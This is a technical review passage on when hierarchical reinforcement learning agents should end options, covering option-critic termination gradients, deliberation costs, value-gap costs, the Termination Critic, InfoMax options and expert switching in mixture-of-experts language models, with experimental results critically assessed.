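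Liu and Jing give an example with one state and two options. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while the bad option always gives 0.5. The agent starts by trying each option twice, the good one first. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates its value at 0 and the bad option's at 0.5. The agent is now running the bad option, and the bonus for the neglected good option grows until the agent would choose it if the bad option ended. But the termination rule compares only the estimates, 0.5 and 0, so the bad option continues. The agent never tries the good option again and never corrects its estimate.

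The standard measure of such losses is regret, the expected reward an agent misses compared with always taking the best action. In the unlucky case, the agent loses a quarter of a point per step from the third step on. Over T steps, the regret of the learned rule is therefore at least

(1/16) × (1/4) × (T − 2) = (T − 2)/64.

For an agent that ends its option at every step, the regret is at most

64 ln T + ½(1 + π²/3).

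The first expression grows in proportion to time, and the second grows more and more slowly. After a million steps, the learned rule has lost at least 15,625 points on average, while ending at every step has lost at most 886.

Splitting the experience into episodes does not necessarily help. In a second example, each episode has two steps. Only the bad option is available at the first step, so the agent always reaches the second with that option running. After the same unlucky start, the rule continues the bad option in every later episode.

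Liu and Jing also give an example in which the learned rule does better than the control. The good option always gives a reward of 1, the bad one always gives 0, and the agent tries the good one last. Under the learned rule, the agent then stays with the good option forever, for a total regret of 2. The control returns to the bad option at step 11 and again from time to time, because that option's bonus keeps growing. Blocking exploration is useful if the agent is already running the best option. The mathematical result therefore shows that the learned rule has no general guarantee of good performance, but the rule can still help in some cases.

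These examples are consistent with the interruption theorem, for which Sutton and colleagues assumed exact values and a fixed policy over options. In the examples, the values are estimates, and the agent's choice to end or continue an option affects which estimates it gets to correct.

### The four-rooms experiments

Liu and Jing trained agents in the four rooms on a 13 by 13 grid, with the goal in the east doorway and a reward of 1 for reaching it. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and they repeated every condition with 350 random seeds. In the simplest version, every move succeeded. In the others, the agent either slipped to a random neighbouring cell or jumped to a random cell anywhere on the grid, with a probability of a third or a half. The table shows the difference in the average number of steps to the goal over the last 100 training episodes. A negative number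 means the agent with learned termination needed fewer steps than the control.

| Movement | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move works | −23.8% | +0.7% | +11.1% |
| Slips, probability 1/3 | −11.6% | −0.9% | +29.9% |
| Slips, probability 1/2 | −18.8% | +4.8% | +37.0% |
| Jumps, probability 1/3 | −20.0% | +1.8% | +29.9% |
| Jumps, probability 1/2 | −14.6% | +5.0% | +20.6% |

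Learned termination helped by 12–24% with two options and hurt by 11–37% with eight, and all ten of these differences were statistically clear. With four options the effect was small, and in three of the five versions it was indistinguishable from zero. Liu and Jing suggest that the effect reverses because the learned rule has little exploration to block with two options and much more with eight. This is plausible, but the experiment matches the theorem only loosely, because these agents explored by picking a random option one time in ten instead of using a bonus. Liu and Jing also do not report how many exploratory choices the rule blocked.

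Performance during training also depends on how randomly an agent acts, so in a second comparison Liu and Jing stopped all learning, turned off random actions inside the options and calculated the expected number of steps exactly. These agents had trained with a reward of −1 per step. The difference between learned termination and the control disappeared. The agents needed 821 and 822 steps with two options, and 117 and 122 with eight. Since both the reward and the measurement had changed, it is unclear which removed the effect. Both agents improved about eightfold between one option and eight, so the benefit of extra options cannot depend on options lasting several steps.

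Liu and Jing trace the benefit to a defect in the options. The original settings make the policy inside an option almost deterministic after very little experience. With four possible actions, an estimated advantage of just 0.008 raises an action's probability from 25% to over 70%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it above 99.9%. The agent then hardly ever tries the alternatives, so an early mistake becomes permanent. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. In one set of runs, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But the extra options acted as spares, reducing the share of states in which every option was stuck from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

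To check this explanation, they made agents take random actions 10% of the time during the second half of training. With one option, the average number of steps to the goal fell from 307 to 55, and the agent improved for all 350 seeds. With eight options, the average rose slightly, from 56 to 60, so a single working option was about as good as eight mostly defective ones.

The grid agents in both comparisons had stuck options, so choosing again often let them escape a bad policy. The exact percentages may therefore differ for agents whose options work properly.

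The results for neural networks are less clear. Liu and Jing trained small networks on two versions of the four rooms with continuous positions, using 50 seeds for each condition. With eight options, learned termination was 29% faster in one version and 16% slower in the other. Both estimates are very uncertain; the first is compatible with anything from 59% faster to 20% slower. With two options, learned termination was 5% slower in one version and 1% faster in the other. The reversal is therefore well established only for agents that store a separate value for each cell of a small grid.

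### When choosing again is free

When a termination rule is trained only on reward, the agent gains nothing by continuing an option if ending it and choosing again uses up no time or reward, because the agent can then choose any option, including the one it just ended. This requires that all options are available in every state, as Bacon and colleagues assume, and that the agent can resume an option where it left off.

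These conditions often fail outside a grid world. For example, if a meta-agent interrupts a sub-agent halfway through debugging a program, the sub-agent may lose its working notes. Restarting it is then worth less than letting it continue. If the reward reflects this loss, the option advantage can be positive, and the termination gradient will lower β.

If choosing again carries no penalty, a designer who wants options to last has to change the agent's objective. The designer can apply a deliberation cost each time an option ends, or train β on a measure that ignores reward. Liu and Jing regard both as stopgaps and leave open whether either can be shown to improve performance.

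When a stop action ends the whole task, continuing can be worth more than the stop reward. When it is, training makes stopping less likely, so the same cause of collapse does not apply.

However, the trap in Liu and Jing's first example can also occur with a stop action. A fixed stop reward is guaranteed, like the 0.5 from the bad option, while the result of continuing is uncertain. If an agent has a 20% chance of success on some type of task, its first eight attempts will all fail about 17% of the time. An agent that learns from those failures to stop on every such task never sees the later successes that would have corrected its estimate.

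## Charging a deliberation cost for changing behaviour

Options collapse to single steps because the agent loses no reward by choosing again. Harb and colleagues added a deliberation cost, η, which training subtracts from the reward each time an option ends and the agent chooses a new one. This makes options last longer, but it is much less certain that it makes the agent better at its task, because the scores in the original experiments varied erratically with η.

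### Why choosing should cost something

An agent with unlimited time and computing power doesn't need options, since it can do at least as well by choosing every action separately. Harb and colleagues start from bounded rationality, the view associated with Herbert Simon that a theory of good decisions must account for the decision-maker's limited resources. On this view, good options are those that let the agent learn and plan faster. The researchers assume that following an option takes almost no effort and that picking the next one takes much more, for example because the agent has to simulate what each option would lead to. Longer options also make behaviour easier to explain, since the name of one option can stand for many actions.

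The longer an option lasts, the more steps share the charge for ending it. Suppose an option continues with the same probability κ in every state. Its expected duration, with later steps discounted, is 1/(1 − γκ), so the average cost per step is

η × (1 − γκ).

With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.9 and η = 0.02, the option lasts about 9.2 discounted steps and its deliberation cost is 0.0022 per step. An option that always ends after one step has κ = 0 and a deliberation cost of 0.02 per step, about nine times as much.

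In the game-playing agents that Harb and colleagues trained, the charge η corresponds to little real computation. The agent has to evaluate β after every step to know whether the option continues, and this takes a pass through the same network that produces the option values. The agent therefore does most of the computation needed to choose an option even when it keeps the current one. For these agents, η mainly serves to lengthen options. It would correspond more closely to real computation in a system like that of Wu and colleagues, where the meta-agent has to read a sub-agent's results and decide what to do next each time it regains control.

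### From a price to a margin

Harb and colleagues first state the problem as a limit. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected number of endings, discounted like the reward, below some number. Solving this exactly is expensive and requires methods that do not suit an agent learning by trial and error, so they replace the limit with a price:

objective = expected return − η × expected discounted number of endings.

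The deliberation cost applies even if the agent picks the same option again, so the agent is now penalised for ending an option at every step and immediately resuming it.

A short paper by Harb, Bacon and Precup, *Asynchronous Advantage Option-Critic with Deliberation Cost*, gives the simplest derivation of the new termination gradient. With a cost, choosing again is worth only V − η instead of V, so the value on arrival becomes

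U = (1 − β)Q + β(V − η) = Q − β(A + η),

where A is the option advantage, Q − V. The same reasoning as before then gives the update

ϑ ← ϑ − α × (∂β/∂ϑ) × (A + η).

The only difference from the earlier update is the added η, but the agent also has to learn values that include the charge. If it takes an action in state s and arrives in s′, the value of continuing option o from s is the average of

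r + γ × [Q(s′, o) − β(s′, o) × (A(s′, o) + η)]

over the actions the option might take and the states they might lead to. The 2017 preprint leaves out the γ when it states this equation without a cost, and Harb and colleagues restored it in the version they published in 2018. Anyone who works from the published pseudocode should also check the sign of the charge, because the pseudocode adds it to the reward where the derivation subtracts it.

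The added η works as a margin. Training makes an option more likely to end only if choosing again is better by more than η. With η = 0.02:

- an advantage of −0.01 gives −0.01 + 0.02 = +0.01, so β falls and the option persists
- an advantage of −0.05 gives −0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03, so β rises and the option becomes more likely to end.

The margin matters most for the best available option. Its advantage is zero if the agent always picks the best option, so A + η is 0.02, and β falls again after a temporary error has raised it. The margin hardly affects a clearly bad option. In the four-rooms example, the option leading to the wrong hallway had an advantage of −0.34, so A + η is −0.32.

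Harb and colleagues suggest that the margin can also correct for errors in the value estimates. The margin needed depends on the size of the errors and the number of options. In the previous section's example of two equally good options, with estimates 0.05 too high or too low, the current option appeared worse by 0.025 on average. A margin of 0.02 slows the upward drift of β, and a margin of 0.03 reverses it. With eight equally good options, the current option appeared worse by about 0.05 on average, so the margin would have to be larger than that.

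A larger margin also keeps the agent in options that really are worse than the alternatives. The agent now maximises reward minus deliberation costs, and Harb and colleagues call the best policy over options for this objective η-optimal. Their guarantee that this policy is also the best for the task itself holds only when η is zero.

The effect of η depends on the scale of the rewards. A cost of 0.02 is enough to keep an option running when the advantage is −0.01, but if a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the advantage becomes −0.1 and the same cost is too small. Harb and colleagues found that the same cost reduced terminations by different amounts in different games, which they attributed to differences in the size of the returns.

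### How far ahead to count the costs

An agent can discount future costs by a different factor from future rewards. The factor for costs is written λ in the preprint and τ in the published paper. A cost k steps ahead is multiplied by λᵏ. At λ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its size, and at λ = 0 only the immediate cost counts.

With λ = 0, the update still uses A + η, but Q and V include only the task reward. This is simpler, because the agent doesn't have to predict its own future endings, but it can make the agent put off a switch that it will soon have to make anyway. Harb, Bacon and Precup describe such a case. Suppose η is 0.02 and the current option is 0.015 worse than the best alternative. In the next state it will be so much worse that the agent is certain to end it, while the alternative would run to the end of the episode. With λ = 0, the update uses

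−0.015 + 0.02 = +0.005,

so training favours continuing. Yet continuing only delays the charge by one step. With λ = γ = 0.99, the value of continuing includes the next step's charge of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198, and the update uses

−0.015 − 0.0198 + 0.02 = −0.0148,

so training favours ending the option now. Harb and colleagues add that λ should suit the capacity of the agent's network, since predicting costs far into the future is harder.

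The choice of λ also matters for an agent that can stop the whole task. If its values include future deliberation costs, those costs can make quitting worthwhile, just as a per-step penalty can. With λ = 0, the deliberation cost affects only the termination functions, so it doesn't change the value of continuing the task.

### Earlier margins

Two earlier methods used a margin without deriving it from a cost. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options (TRIO)*, modified the interruption rule, which ends an option whenever Q < V. In their version, an option ends only if

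Q < V − ρ,

where the penalty ρ can depend on how long the option has been running. Their agent plans with a known model of its environment instead of learning by trial and error. It repeatedly calculates the values, shortens the options where the rule allows, and calculates the values again. The penalty applies only where the previous version of an option carried on, because otherwise the method could alternate forever between two versions. With this restriction, Mann and colleagues proved that it settles on a solution, though not necessarily the best one.

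The first test used a simulated bus network. Each of the four original options was a bus route that ran in one direction without stopping, so nobody could get off at a new shopping centre. Interrupting the options created the missing stops. Adding a constant penalty of 0.05 reduced the number of stops, and the journey was still optimal. In a second test, the agent decided when to restock a warehouse. Larger penalties gave longer options but worse results, because restocking at the wrong moment is expensive.

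In the first option-critic agents that played Atari games, Bacon and colleagues added a fixed margin of 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. They did not change the values, so this is the same as a deliberation cost of 0.01 with λ = 0. They described the margin as a way to counter the shrinking of options.

### The Atari experiments

Harb and colleagues built asynchronous advantage option-critic (A2OC) to test the deliberation cost. A2OC runs several copies of the agent at once, usually 16, and pools what they learn in a single network. One part of the network processes the screen image, and separate outputs give each option's policy, termination probability and value. Nine times in ten, the agent picks the option with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it picks one at random.

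They trained agents on four Atari games, Amidar, Asterix, Breakout and Hero, for up to 80 million frames. In each game, one agent had no deliberation cost. The others used nine combinations of η and λ, with η between 0.01 and 0.03 when λ = 0, and between 0.005 and 0.03 when λ = γ.

Raising η quickly lowered the average termination probability, so options lasted longer. In Amidar, where the player moves along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies, the agent without a cost switched options at every step. With a cost, it followed the same option along a stretch of the grid and ended it only at certain intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. These are sensible places to choose a new option, although the evidence consists of pictures of the agent's path in one game.

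The effect on scores is much harder to judge. The preprint reports one score per setting and does not state how many runs produced it. The published paper replaces these scores with averages over five runs. The table gives the score without a deliberation cost, and the lowest and highest scores among the nine settings with a cost.

| Game | Preprint, no cost | Preprint, with a cost | Published, no cost | Published, with a cost |
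|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 285 to 880 | 503 | 742 to 830 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 700 to 8,700 | 7,543 | 4,798 to 7,799 |
| Breakout | 395 | 182 to 430 | 366 | 373 to 399 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 0 to 20,100 | 12,254 | 10,753 to 28,844 |

In the preprint, the agent scored 2,625 in Hero without a cost and 20,100 with η = 0.02 and λ = 0. With λ = γ, it scored 0 at η = 0.005 and 13,835 at η = 0.01. The score of 0 is probably due to chance differences between training runs rather than the very small cost, since the agent did reasonably well with no cost and much better with a slightly larger one. The setting that scored 0 also averaged 10,753 over five runs.

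The results for Asterix changed even more. In the preprint, eight of the nine settings with a deliberation cost beat the agent without one, but in the published averages eight of the nine did worse, by up to 36%. The best setting also changed in all four games, so a designer who had used the preprint to choose η would have been relying largely on noise.

The averages support a benefit in some games. In Amidar, every setting with a cost beat the agent without one by a wide margin, and in Hero eight of nine did. The gain in Breakout was only 2% to 9%. Since the paper gives no measure of how much the five runs differed, it is unclear how reliable even the larger gains are. The results also give no sign that looking ahead to future charges helps. The paper reports three values of η with both λ = 0 and λ = γ in each of the four games. The simpler method, λ = 0, scored higher in nine of these twelve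 comparisons.

Even where a deliberation cost raised the score, longer options may not be the reason. A2OC updates its network after short stretches of play, whose length depends on when the current option ends. In the short paper, a stretch lasted between five and 30 steps. An agent whose options end constantly therefore learns from short stretches, while one with long options learns from rewards up to 30 steps ahead. Learning from longer stretches can itself speed up training. Neither paper tests this effect separately or trains a matching agent without options. The scores they quote for such an agent come from games with different starting positions, so they cannot show whether using options was worthwhile.

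### When to introduce the cost

In the short paper, Harb, Bacon and Precup found that the timing of the cost matters as well as its size. When they applied a high cost from the start, options lasted for entire episodes. They believe this happened because option values are random at first, so one option has the highest value by chance, the cost keeps it running, and the agent never learns the values of the others. They therefore raised the cost gradually over the first half of training and held it constant afterwards.

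Even with this schedule, the best cost depended on the game. In Alien, a final cost of 0.025 gave longer options and better scores than 0.01. In Asterix, the higher cost lengthened the options early and slowed learning. With 0.01, the options stayed short until halfway through training, and the agent overtook the others once its options began to lengthen. This fits the idea that an agent should learn several useful options before it commits to any of them for long, but the evidence is a single pattern from one game.

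### Later tests of a fixed cost

In *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017) extended the method to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous quantities instead of button presses. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated each experiment with 12 random seeds. On most tasks, agents with two options and a deliberation cost learned faster and did better than agents without options.

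Again, it is unclear how much the cost contributed. On the standard walking and hopping tasks, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start of an episode and then never used it again, so there was little switching to discourage. Options helped most clearly on a task with more distinct parts, in which a one-legged hopper has to get past slippery blocks. Only the agent with options solved this task, using one option for ordinary hopping and both for passing a block.

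Klissarov and colleagues found that the gains did not grow in proportion to η, which they attributed to returns varying in size between tasks and during training. To keep the termination gradient stable, they had also divided the rewards by ten for the agents with options, which makes any given η ten times as large relative to the values. They concluded that having to tune the cost by hand is a problem and that the agent should ideally learn it.

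In a more recent test, Ammoura and colleagues found no benefit from a fixed cost in the four rooms. They trained option-critic agents with ten random seeds for each setting. Costs of 0.005 and 0.01 lengthened the average option from 1.46 steps to 1.73 and 2.33, but the agents needed 33.0 and 30.2 steps to reach the goal, compared with 26.6 without a cost. The results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 21 steps at the lower cost, so they do not establish that the cost did harm either.

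Some of the instability comes from the way these agents learn. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, point out that the derivation of option-critic assumes separate parameters for the option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. In a neural network, these components share most of their parameters, so an update to one also changes the others. They derived a gradient for the whole network, which emphasises updates to the policy over options in states where the current option is likely to end, since the agent is more likely to use that policy there.

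The correction matters little when options end at every step, and matters more as options last longer. On three Atari games, Riemer and colleagues raised η in stages from 0 to 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. When η reached 1.0, the standard method became unstable in all three games, while the corrected method was much more stable. They then trained both methods on seven games with η fixed at 0.3. After 25 million steps, the corrected method had the higher average score in every game, for example 318 against 29 in James Bond.

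A poor score at a high η can therefore come from a faulty update or a badly chosen cost. But even with the correction, η still has to be chosen for each task. With the same cost of 0.3, the corrected method's options lasted 5.5 steps on average in James Bond and 1,266 in Tutankham.

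## Choosing the size of the cost, or training termination without it

A fixed deliberation cost works only if it suits the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes while an agent learns. Researchers have since tried to avoid tuning the cost by hand, either by adjusting it during training or by leaving reward out of the termination function and training options to end in predictable places. The results are mixed, and some of the difficulties would also arise with a reward for stopping.

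### A cost that falls as an option persists

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, replaced the fixed cost with

η = 1/(1 + κ),

where κ counts how many times in a row the agent has ended an option and then picked the same one again. The cost is 1 after a switch to a different option, 0.5 after one repeat and 0.1 after nine. The idea is to discourage constant switching but let the agent move on from an option it has used for a long time.

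On four control tasks, each run ten times, this agent earned more reward during training than an option-critic agent without a cost. It averaged 415 compared with 329 for balancing a pole on a cart, 226 compared with 191 for landing a spacecraft, 2,001 compared with 1,738 for a running cheetah, and 1,287 compared with 681 for a four-legged robot. However, Leal and colleagues did not compare their method with a fixed cost, so these results show at most that their method is better than having no cost.

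The formula has no number to tune, but its effect depends on the size of the rewards. If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, option values lie between 0 and 1, and the option advantage A cannot fall below −1. Just after a switch, η is 1, so the sum A + η in the termination gradient cannot be negative. Training then makes the new option less likely to end, however bad it is. If rewards are in the thousands, the same cost has almost no effect.

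The formula also counts repeated choices instead of steps. If an option ends after every step and the agent keeps picking it, the cost falls each time, even though a deliberation cost is supposed to prevent this behaviour.

Anyone who implements the method should check two lines of the published pseudocode. One adds the termination update where the derivation subtracts it. The other overwrites the previous option with the newly chosen one too early, so κ would never return to zero and the cost would fade during training.

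Leal and colleagues warn that an agent may rely too heavily on one option, and suggest smoothing the changes in κ. Ammoura and colleagues saw something like this when they tested the method in the four-rooms environment. Options lasted 27 steps on average, and the agent needed 68.7 steps to reach the goal, compared with 26.6 for an agent without a deliberation cost.

### A cost equal to the value the agent would lose

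Ammoura and colleagues argue that an option's length is a poor guide to whether the agent should keep it. Their own method, Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic, aims for a cost of

max(0, value of the current option − value of the best other option).

In the earlier example, the option leading to the goal was worth 0.73 and the option leading to the wrong hallway was worth 0.39. Ending the good option therefore has a cost of 0.34, and ending the bad one has no cost.

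For an agent that always picks the best option, this changes the termination gradient in a simple way. The best option has an advantage of zero and a cost equal to its lead over the runner-up. Any other option has a negative advantage and no cost. In both cases, apart from a small difference in discounting, the sum of the two is

A + cost = value of the current option − value of the best other option.

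The sum is +0.34 for the good option and −0.34 for the bad one. With a fixed cost of 0.02, the sums were +0.02 and −0.32, so the new method discourages terminating the good option much more strongly. The cost also scales with the rewards, because the gap between the options does.

The method is less effective against errors in the value estimates. In the earlier example of two equally good options whose estimates are 0.05 too high or too low, the errors now cancel on average and β no longer drifts upwards. With four such options, at least one of the three alternatives is usually overestimated, and the average sum is −0.038, close to the −0.044 without any cost.

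Ammoura and colleagues show why the agent can't learn the cost from reward, which Klissarov and colleagues had hoped it could do. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, a lower cost always gives a higher return, because training subtracts the cost from the reward. For example, an agent that ends its options 17 times in an episode loses 0.34 at a cost of 0.02, ignoring discounting, and 0.17 at a cost of 0.01. Training therefore pushes the cost down to zero. It would likewise raise a termination bonus without limit if nothing capped it, so either number has to be set by a criterion other than the return.

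Ammoura and colleagues train a separate function to predict the value gap, and base the cost on its prediction. The value estimates include the cost, so each depends on the other. The researchers leave open whether the two always converge.

The table shows their results in the four rooms after 5,000 training episodes, as the mean ± standard deviation over ten random seeds.

| Cost | Steps to the goal | Steps per option | Endings per episode | Switches to another option |
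|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Duration-dependent | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Value gap | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The agent with the value-gap cost took the shortest routes, although its options lasted only three steps on average. When it ended an option, it switched to a different one about 74% of the time, compared with 43% for the agent without a cost, which more often wasted the ending by picking the same option again. Its routes were 7.5 steps shorter than that agent's, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out.

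The second test was a pinball task, in which the agent steers a ball past obstacles to a goal. After 250 episodes, the researchers moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, the agent with the value-gap cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-dependent one. Ammoura and colleagues explain that the old options lose value when the goal moves, so the gap shrinks and the agent becomes freer to switch options.

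The results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 27, 38 and 27 percentage points. Each seed's score covers ten episodes, so it must be a multiple of 10%. The published average and spread for the fixed cost are therefore possible only if eight seeds scored 0%, one scored 80% and one scored 100%. With the same discount, every seed eventually recovered under all three methods. Over the full 250 episodes after the move, success averaged 97% with the value-gap cost, 88% with the fixed cost and 89% with the duration-dependent cost.

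A more serious problem is that the two rival costs were probably too small to matter. Reaching the goal in pinball earns 10,000, and every step has a penalty of 1 or 5. The fixed cost was 0.02, and the duration-dependent cost was never more than 1. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, which they do not mention, agents trained with either cost behaved almost like agents without one. In that case, the experiment shows that a cost proportionate to the rewards can help, but not that the value gap is better than a well-chosen fixed cost.

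### Weighing the cost against growing errors

A deliberation cost gives an agent a reason to keep an option but does not account for the risk of keeping it too long. *Discovering Temporal Structure* points out that under call-and-return execution, the agent cannot switch options before the current one terminates, even if what it encounters makes that option a poor choice.

*The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (ICML 2026) analyses this risk for agents that plan with an approximate model of their environment. Small model errors compound over the course of an option, so plans with long options are less reliable. The paper defines a commitment loss, which combines the deliberation cost with the effect of these errors, and derives the termination probabilities that minimize it.

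It does this for two sources of error. In one, the agent learns its model from limited data, so the predictions are slightly wrong from the start. In the other, an outside influence changes while the option runs, and the agent observes it only when the option ends. A delivery robot that checks the traffic only between stops would have this problem.

A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows the shape of the trade-off. Suppose each option lasts d steps and ending it has a cost of η. Suppose also that prediction errors cause no loss in the first step after a decision, a loss of ε in the second, 2ε in the third, and so on. The average loss per step is then

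η/d + ε(d − 1)/2,

which is smallest when d is about √(2η/ε). With η = 0.02 and ε = 0.0004, the best length is ten steps, for a loss of 0.0038 per step. Options of five or twenty steps both give 0.0048. If the deliberation cost is four times as high, the best length only doubles.

On this view, η should be the real cost of making a decision, which a designer can measure, rather than a number tuned until the options look sensible. The designer also has to know how quickly errors grow, so the approach is most useful for agents that plan. The Atari agents in the previous section learned without a model of the game, so errors of this kind cannot explain why their scores varied erratically with η.

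### Ending where the result is predictable

The Termination Critic, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids the deliberation cost by training the termination function β without reward. The policies inside the options still learn from reward, but β is trained to make the state where each option ends as predictable as possible. The reasoning is that options are useful mainly because they compress information. An agent can plan with an option more easily if it knows where the option leads.

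The measure of unpredictability is entropy. For an option that ends in each state x with probability P(x), it is

H = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x).

An option that always ends in the same hallway has an entropy of 0 bits. The entropy is 1 bit if the option ends in either of two hallways equally often, and 3 bits if it has eight equally likely end states. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculate P over all the states where the option starts, because otherwise an option could end in a different place for every starting point and still count as perfectly predictable.

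To reduce the entropy, the agent learns a model of where each option ends from each state. This model plays the part that the value estimates play in option-critic, which is why the method has "critic" in its name. After an option has run, training looks at each state x that the agent passed through and compares it with the state where the option actually ended, x_f. The main part of the update to β in state x is proportional to

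log P(x) − log P(x_f).

For example, suppose an option ends in a hallway 60% of the time and in a cell in the middle of a room 5% of the time. If the agent passes through the cell and ends in the hallway, the update for the cell is ln(0.05/0.60) = −2.5, so the option becomes less likely to end there. If the agent passes through the hallway and ends in the cell, the update for the hallway is +2.5. The option therefore comes to end more often in the states where it already ends most. A second term corrects for the starting point, since a state where the option often ends from one start may be an unusual place to end from another.

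This rule doesn't use the option values, so random errors in them cannot push β upwards. But any single end state gives an entropy of zero, so the objective doesn't determine which one the agent should choose. In a three-state example, the method converged on the state the agent visited most, unless the initial termination probability there was too low.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the Termination Critic to option-critic with a deliberation cost, in a version of the four-rooms task that the agent sees as an image. The goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. Only the policy over options received the goal's location, so the options had to be useful for several goals. The Termination Critic usually learned options that ended in small, distinct regions. With a deliberation cost, the termination probability β tended towards 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. The Termination Critic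 also earned more reward throughout training, averaged over all the settings tried for each method.

They then tested whether the options helped an agent plan routes to goals across the whole grid. Options from the agent with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than single moves. The Termination Critic's options did about as well as the better sets of options whose destinations were chosen at random.

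This evidence comes from one small environment and may be hard to reproduce. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, left the Termination Critic out of their comparisons because they could not reliably reproduce its published results with their own implementation. The entropy formula also makes sense only if every option eventually ends, because an option that never ends has no end states and gets a perfect score of zero. The method did not learn such options in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues say that preventing them in general is an open problem.

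Predictability is also a poor objective for a stop action. An option that always runs into the same dead end has a predictable result, and so does an agent that gives up on every task. To learn whether stopping is worthwhile, an agent needs some information about success.

### Making options end in different places

Nothing in the Termination Critic's objective keeps all the options from ending in the same state, which would make them useless for exploring. Kanagawa and Kaneko therefore changed the objective to

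(entropy of the end state) − (entropy of the end state once the option is known),

with both parts calculated for a given starting state. This quantity is the mutual information between the option and the place where it ends. If four equally common options each lead from the same start to a different place, it is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same place, it is 0.

Estimating the probability of every possible end state is hard in a large environment. Kanagawa and Kaneko's method, InfoMax Option Critic, instead trains a classifier to predict which option was running, given the states where it started and ended. An option becomes more likely to end in states that identify it clearly. If the classifier would give the option a 90% probability had it ended in a state along the way, but gives it only 50% at the actual end, β rises in the earlier state.

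One experiment used four rooms with two nearby goals worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2. Over ten trials, an agent without options always ended up at a nearby goal, agents with the usual termination gradient found the distant goal only occasionally, and the InfoMax agent found it in most trials. In a version with a simulated rolling ball, the InfoMax agent found the best goal in four trials out of five.

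Some of the improvement comes from changes to how the agent chooses options and estimates advantages, rather than from the termination objective. In a billiards task where the goals moved every million steps, an agent with these changes but the usual termination gradient did as well as the InfoMax agent. The four-rooms results are better evidence for the new objective, because they include a comparison with an agent that had the same changes.

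### Keeping experts in memory

Recent work on large language models has returned to a fixed deliberation cost, for a problem where switching causes a real delay. Many of these models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains smaller networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) reports that, in three models, the chosen set changed at nearly every token. These changes cause delays when the experts do not all fit in the graphics processor's memory, because the system has to keep loading new ones.

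Shen and Henderson treat a set of available experts as an option. They added a small controller to every layer of gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and uses four at a time. Each controller makes 16 of the 32 experts available and decides at each token whether to keep that set or choose another. The reward measures how closely the model's predictions match those of the original model, and the termination gradient includes a fixed η, as in the Atari agents.

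They tested each agent on 200 questions from each of MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU). The switch rate is the share of tokens at which the set of experts changes. For the original model, they counted a switch whenever the router selected an expert outside the current set of 16.

| η | Switch rate | MATH | MMLU | MMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
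| Original model | 55–59% | 71.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.02 | about 4% | 64.0% | 72.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.03 | 1.3–1.4% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

With η = 0.02, the model kept about 90% of its accuracy while switching less than a tenth as often. Raising η from 0.03 to 0.04 hardly reduced switching but lowered accuracy by another 3.5 to 7 points. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of six or seven points and comes from a single training run, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain, but accuracy fell as η rose in all three collections.

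Some switching is useful. Permanently keeping the 16 most frequently used experts gave 53.5%, 55.5% and 42.0% on the same tests, well below the controller with η = 0.02. Part of the difference may come from the extra training, since Shen and Henderson also adjusted the model's weights. When they allowed only eight experts at a time, accuracy on MATH fell to 27.5% even at the lowest deliberation cost. The controller switched about twice as often, but this could not make up for a set that was too small.

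Here η has a clearer meaning than in Atari because it corresponds to the time needed to load experts. A designer could in principle measure that time and convert it into a cost, but would still have to judge how much accuracy a second is worth. Shen and Henderson instead tried three values of η and reported the trade-off.

### Deciding how long to act before looking again

Similarly, an agent that uses a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, can either run the model after every action, which is slow, or plan several actions and carry them out without observing the results in between. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, one miscounted push in such a plan can permanently trap a box in a corner.

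*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model with seven billion parameters to choose how long to act as well as what to do. At each decision, the model plans eight actions and chooses whether to carry out the first one, two, four or eight before it looks again. Unlike an option with a learned β, this sequence has a length fixed in advance, so a surprise cannot end it early unless the episode ends.

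PACE has no deliberation cost. It limits the number of decisions in each attempt, for example to six in Sokoban, and an attempt that reaches the limit without finishing earns no reward for success. Harb and colleagues had replaced such a limit with a deliberation cost, but Li and colleagues enforce theirs by ending the attempt. A designer still has to choose the limit, but its meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

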